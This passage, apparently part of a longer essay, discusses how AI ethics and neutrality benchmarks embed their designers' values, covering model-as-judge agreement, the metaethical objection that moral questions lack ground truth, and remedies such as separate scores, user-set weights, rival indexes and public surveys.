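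Claude scored Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models for even-handedness, and its scores across the models had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-5's, which is evidence against models simply favouring their own makers. Political judgements could plausibly pass from one model to the next through training data, because developers train models on text written by other models. How much of a particular value survives the process is uncertain.

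The fourth step is mostly conjecture, but Anthropic's figures include one worrying sign. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human judges in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. If rankers treat agreement as a mark of quality, they will prefer AI judges to people, and a new criterion that the models apply inconsistently will look bad. But the models may agree because they learned from similar data rather than because they are right.

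Recent history is evidence against the fourth step, entrenchment. The Foundation Model Transparency Index kept only 9 of its 100 indicators unchanged in 2025, and the White House told NIST to rewrite parts of its framework after a change of government. Criteria have changed so often that companies might reasonably want them to be more stable. The danger is probably greatest for values that nobody thinks to dispute, because they can pass through all four steps unchallenged.

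### Whether there is a right answer to measure

*Metaethical Perspectives on "Benchmarking" AI Ethics* (2022), by Travis LaCroix and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni, raises a deeper objection. It argues that no benchmark can measure how ethical an AI system is, because moral questions have no ground truth, meaning an answer that is correct whatever the tester thinks. Ordinary benchmarks do have one, such as whether a photograph shows a cat. A "moral" benchmark instead compares a model's answers with the opinions of whoever wrote the answer key. LaCroix and Luccioni prefer to talk about values, because that makes people ask whose values they are.

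Khan and Hadfield-Menell, who tested safety benchmarks, make a milder version of the point. They note that there is often no objective label for whether an answer is unsafe, so testers have to infer harm from signs such as whether the answer gives usable details.

A philosopher who believes in moral truths could reply that disagreement doesn't prove there is no right answer, since people once disagreed about the age of the Earth. Even if there are moral truths, a benchmark's designer has no agreed way to look them up, so the answer key will still contain the designer's best guess.

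Many tests can also avoid the objection by reporting only matters of fact. A chemist can determine, for example, whether an answer contains working instructions for a nerve agent. Penalising such answers is a moral decision, but hardly anybody disputes it. The objection is much stronger against the "machine ethics" scores in TrustLLM and DecodingTrust, which grade moral judgement itself.

The most practical reply is that refusing to measure also favours someone. Models answer questions about abortion or immigration whether or not anyone tests them. Without a test, the developer's choices go unexamined. Before Anthropic compared six models, a user of Llama 4 had no easy way to know that it might help one side of an argument more than the other.

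That reply justifies measuring, but not calling the result "ethics". A score labelled "agreement with the majority of 1,500 English-speaking raters" would be accurate and would tell readers nearly as much as a "morality score". Such labels may be rare because they look much less impressive in advertisements.

### Possible remedies and their costs

The most cautious remedy is to rank models only on harms that nearly everyone condemns, as Artificial Analysis does in the first version of its index. This avoids most disputes over definitions, but it leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, which affect far more users than nerve agents do. If rankings cover only the agreed harms, developers will have less reason to work on the rest. People can also agree that a category is harmful but disagree about what belongs in it. The Chinese standard and American safety tests both list extremism as a harm,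 but a Chinese censor and an American tester would probably classify some political speeches differently.

Publishing separate scores without a total, as Gray Swan does, removes the publisher's weights. Readers could then skip the existential safety column if they reject the forecast behind it. This wouldn't settle the dispute over neutrality, which is about how to calculate the score itself. Someone else may also add up the columns, and a journalist's total could easily be worse than one from a publisher that had thought about the weights.

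Letting users set the weights goes further, and Steinle's preference sampling also lets them say how unsure they are. Users can remove a criterion by setting its weight to zero, but they can't add one that the publisher never measured. Most people will probably leave the settings alone, so the default weights will still spread the values of whoever chose them. Developers can also search for the settings that put them first and advertise those. In the DecodingTrust example, three models could each have come first this way.

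Rival indexes are the best remedy for disputes over definitions, because readers can see how a ranking changes when the definition does. A buyer who compared CAISI's results with a Chinese evaluation of the same models would learn more about both governments than from either evaluation alone. But rival indexes duplicate work, confuse readers and let developers quote only the index they do well on. They also have to be independent. Two neutrality tests that used the same AI judge, or questions from the same party platforms, would tend to agree for reasons unrelated to neutrality.

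An expiry date forces a ranker to defend its criteria again. The Office of Management and Budget's procurement guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the director decides otherwise, but renewing a rule without debate is easy, and the executive order behind the guidance has no expiry date. The Transparency Index found that changing criteria also makes it hard to see whether companies are improving. A ranker could publish a final set of scores under the old criteria alongside the first set under the new ones, though this would mean doing the work twice.

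Finally, a ranker could ask the public how much each criterion should count. That would give the weights more legitimacy than a committee's private choice, but the survey would need a large sample. If half of 300 people surveyed in a country say that privacy matters more than helpfulness, the margin of error is about plus or minus 6 percentage points. With a dozen people it is about 28 points, which is close to useless. Someone also has to decide whether to count people equally, which favours populous countries, or countries equally, which favours small ones.

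A public vote can also be unfair to the people a criterion is meant to protect. If a speech-recognition system works badly for 3% of the population, the other 97% may give fairness a low weight because they have never had the problem. The ranker could set a minimum score for fairness before asking about weights, but that would overrule the public it had decided to consult.
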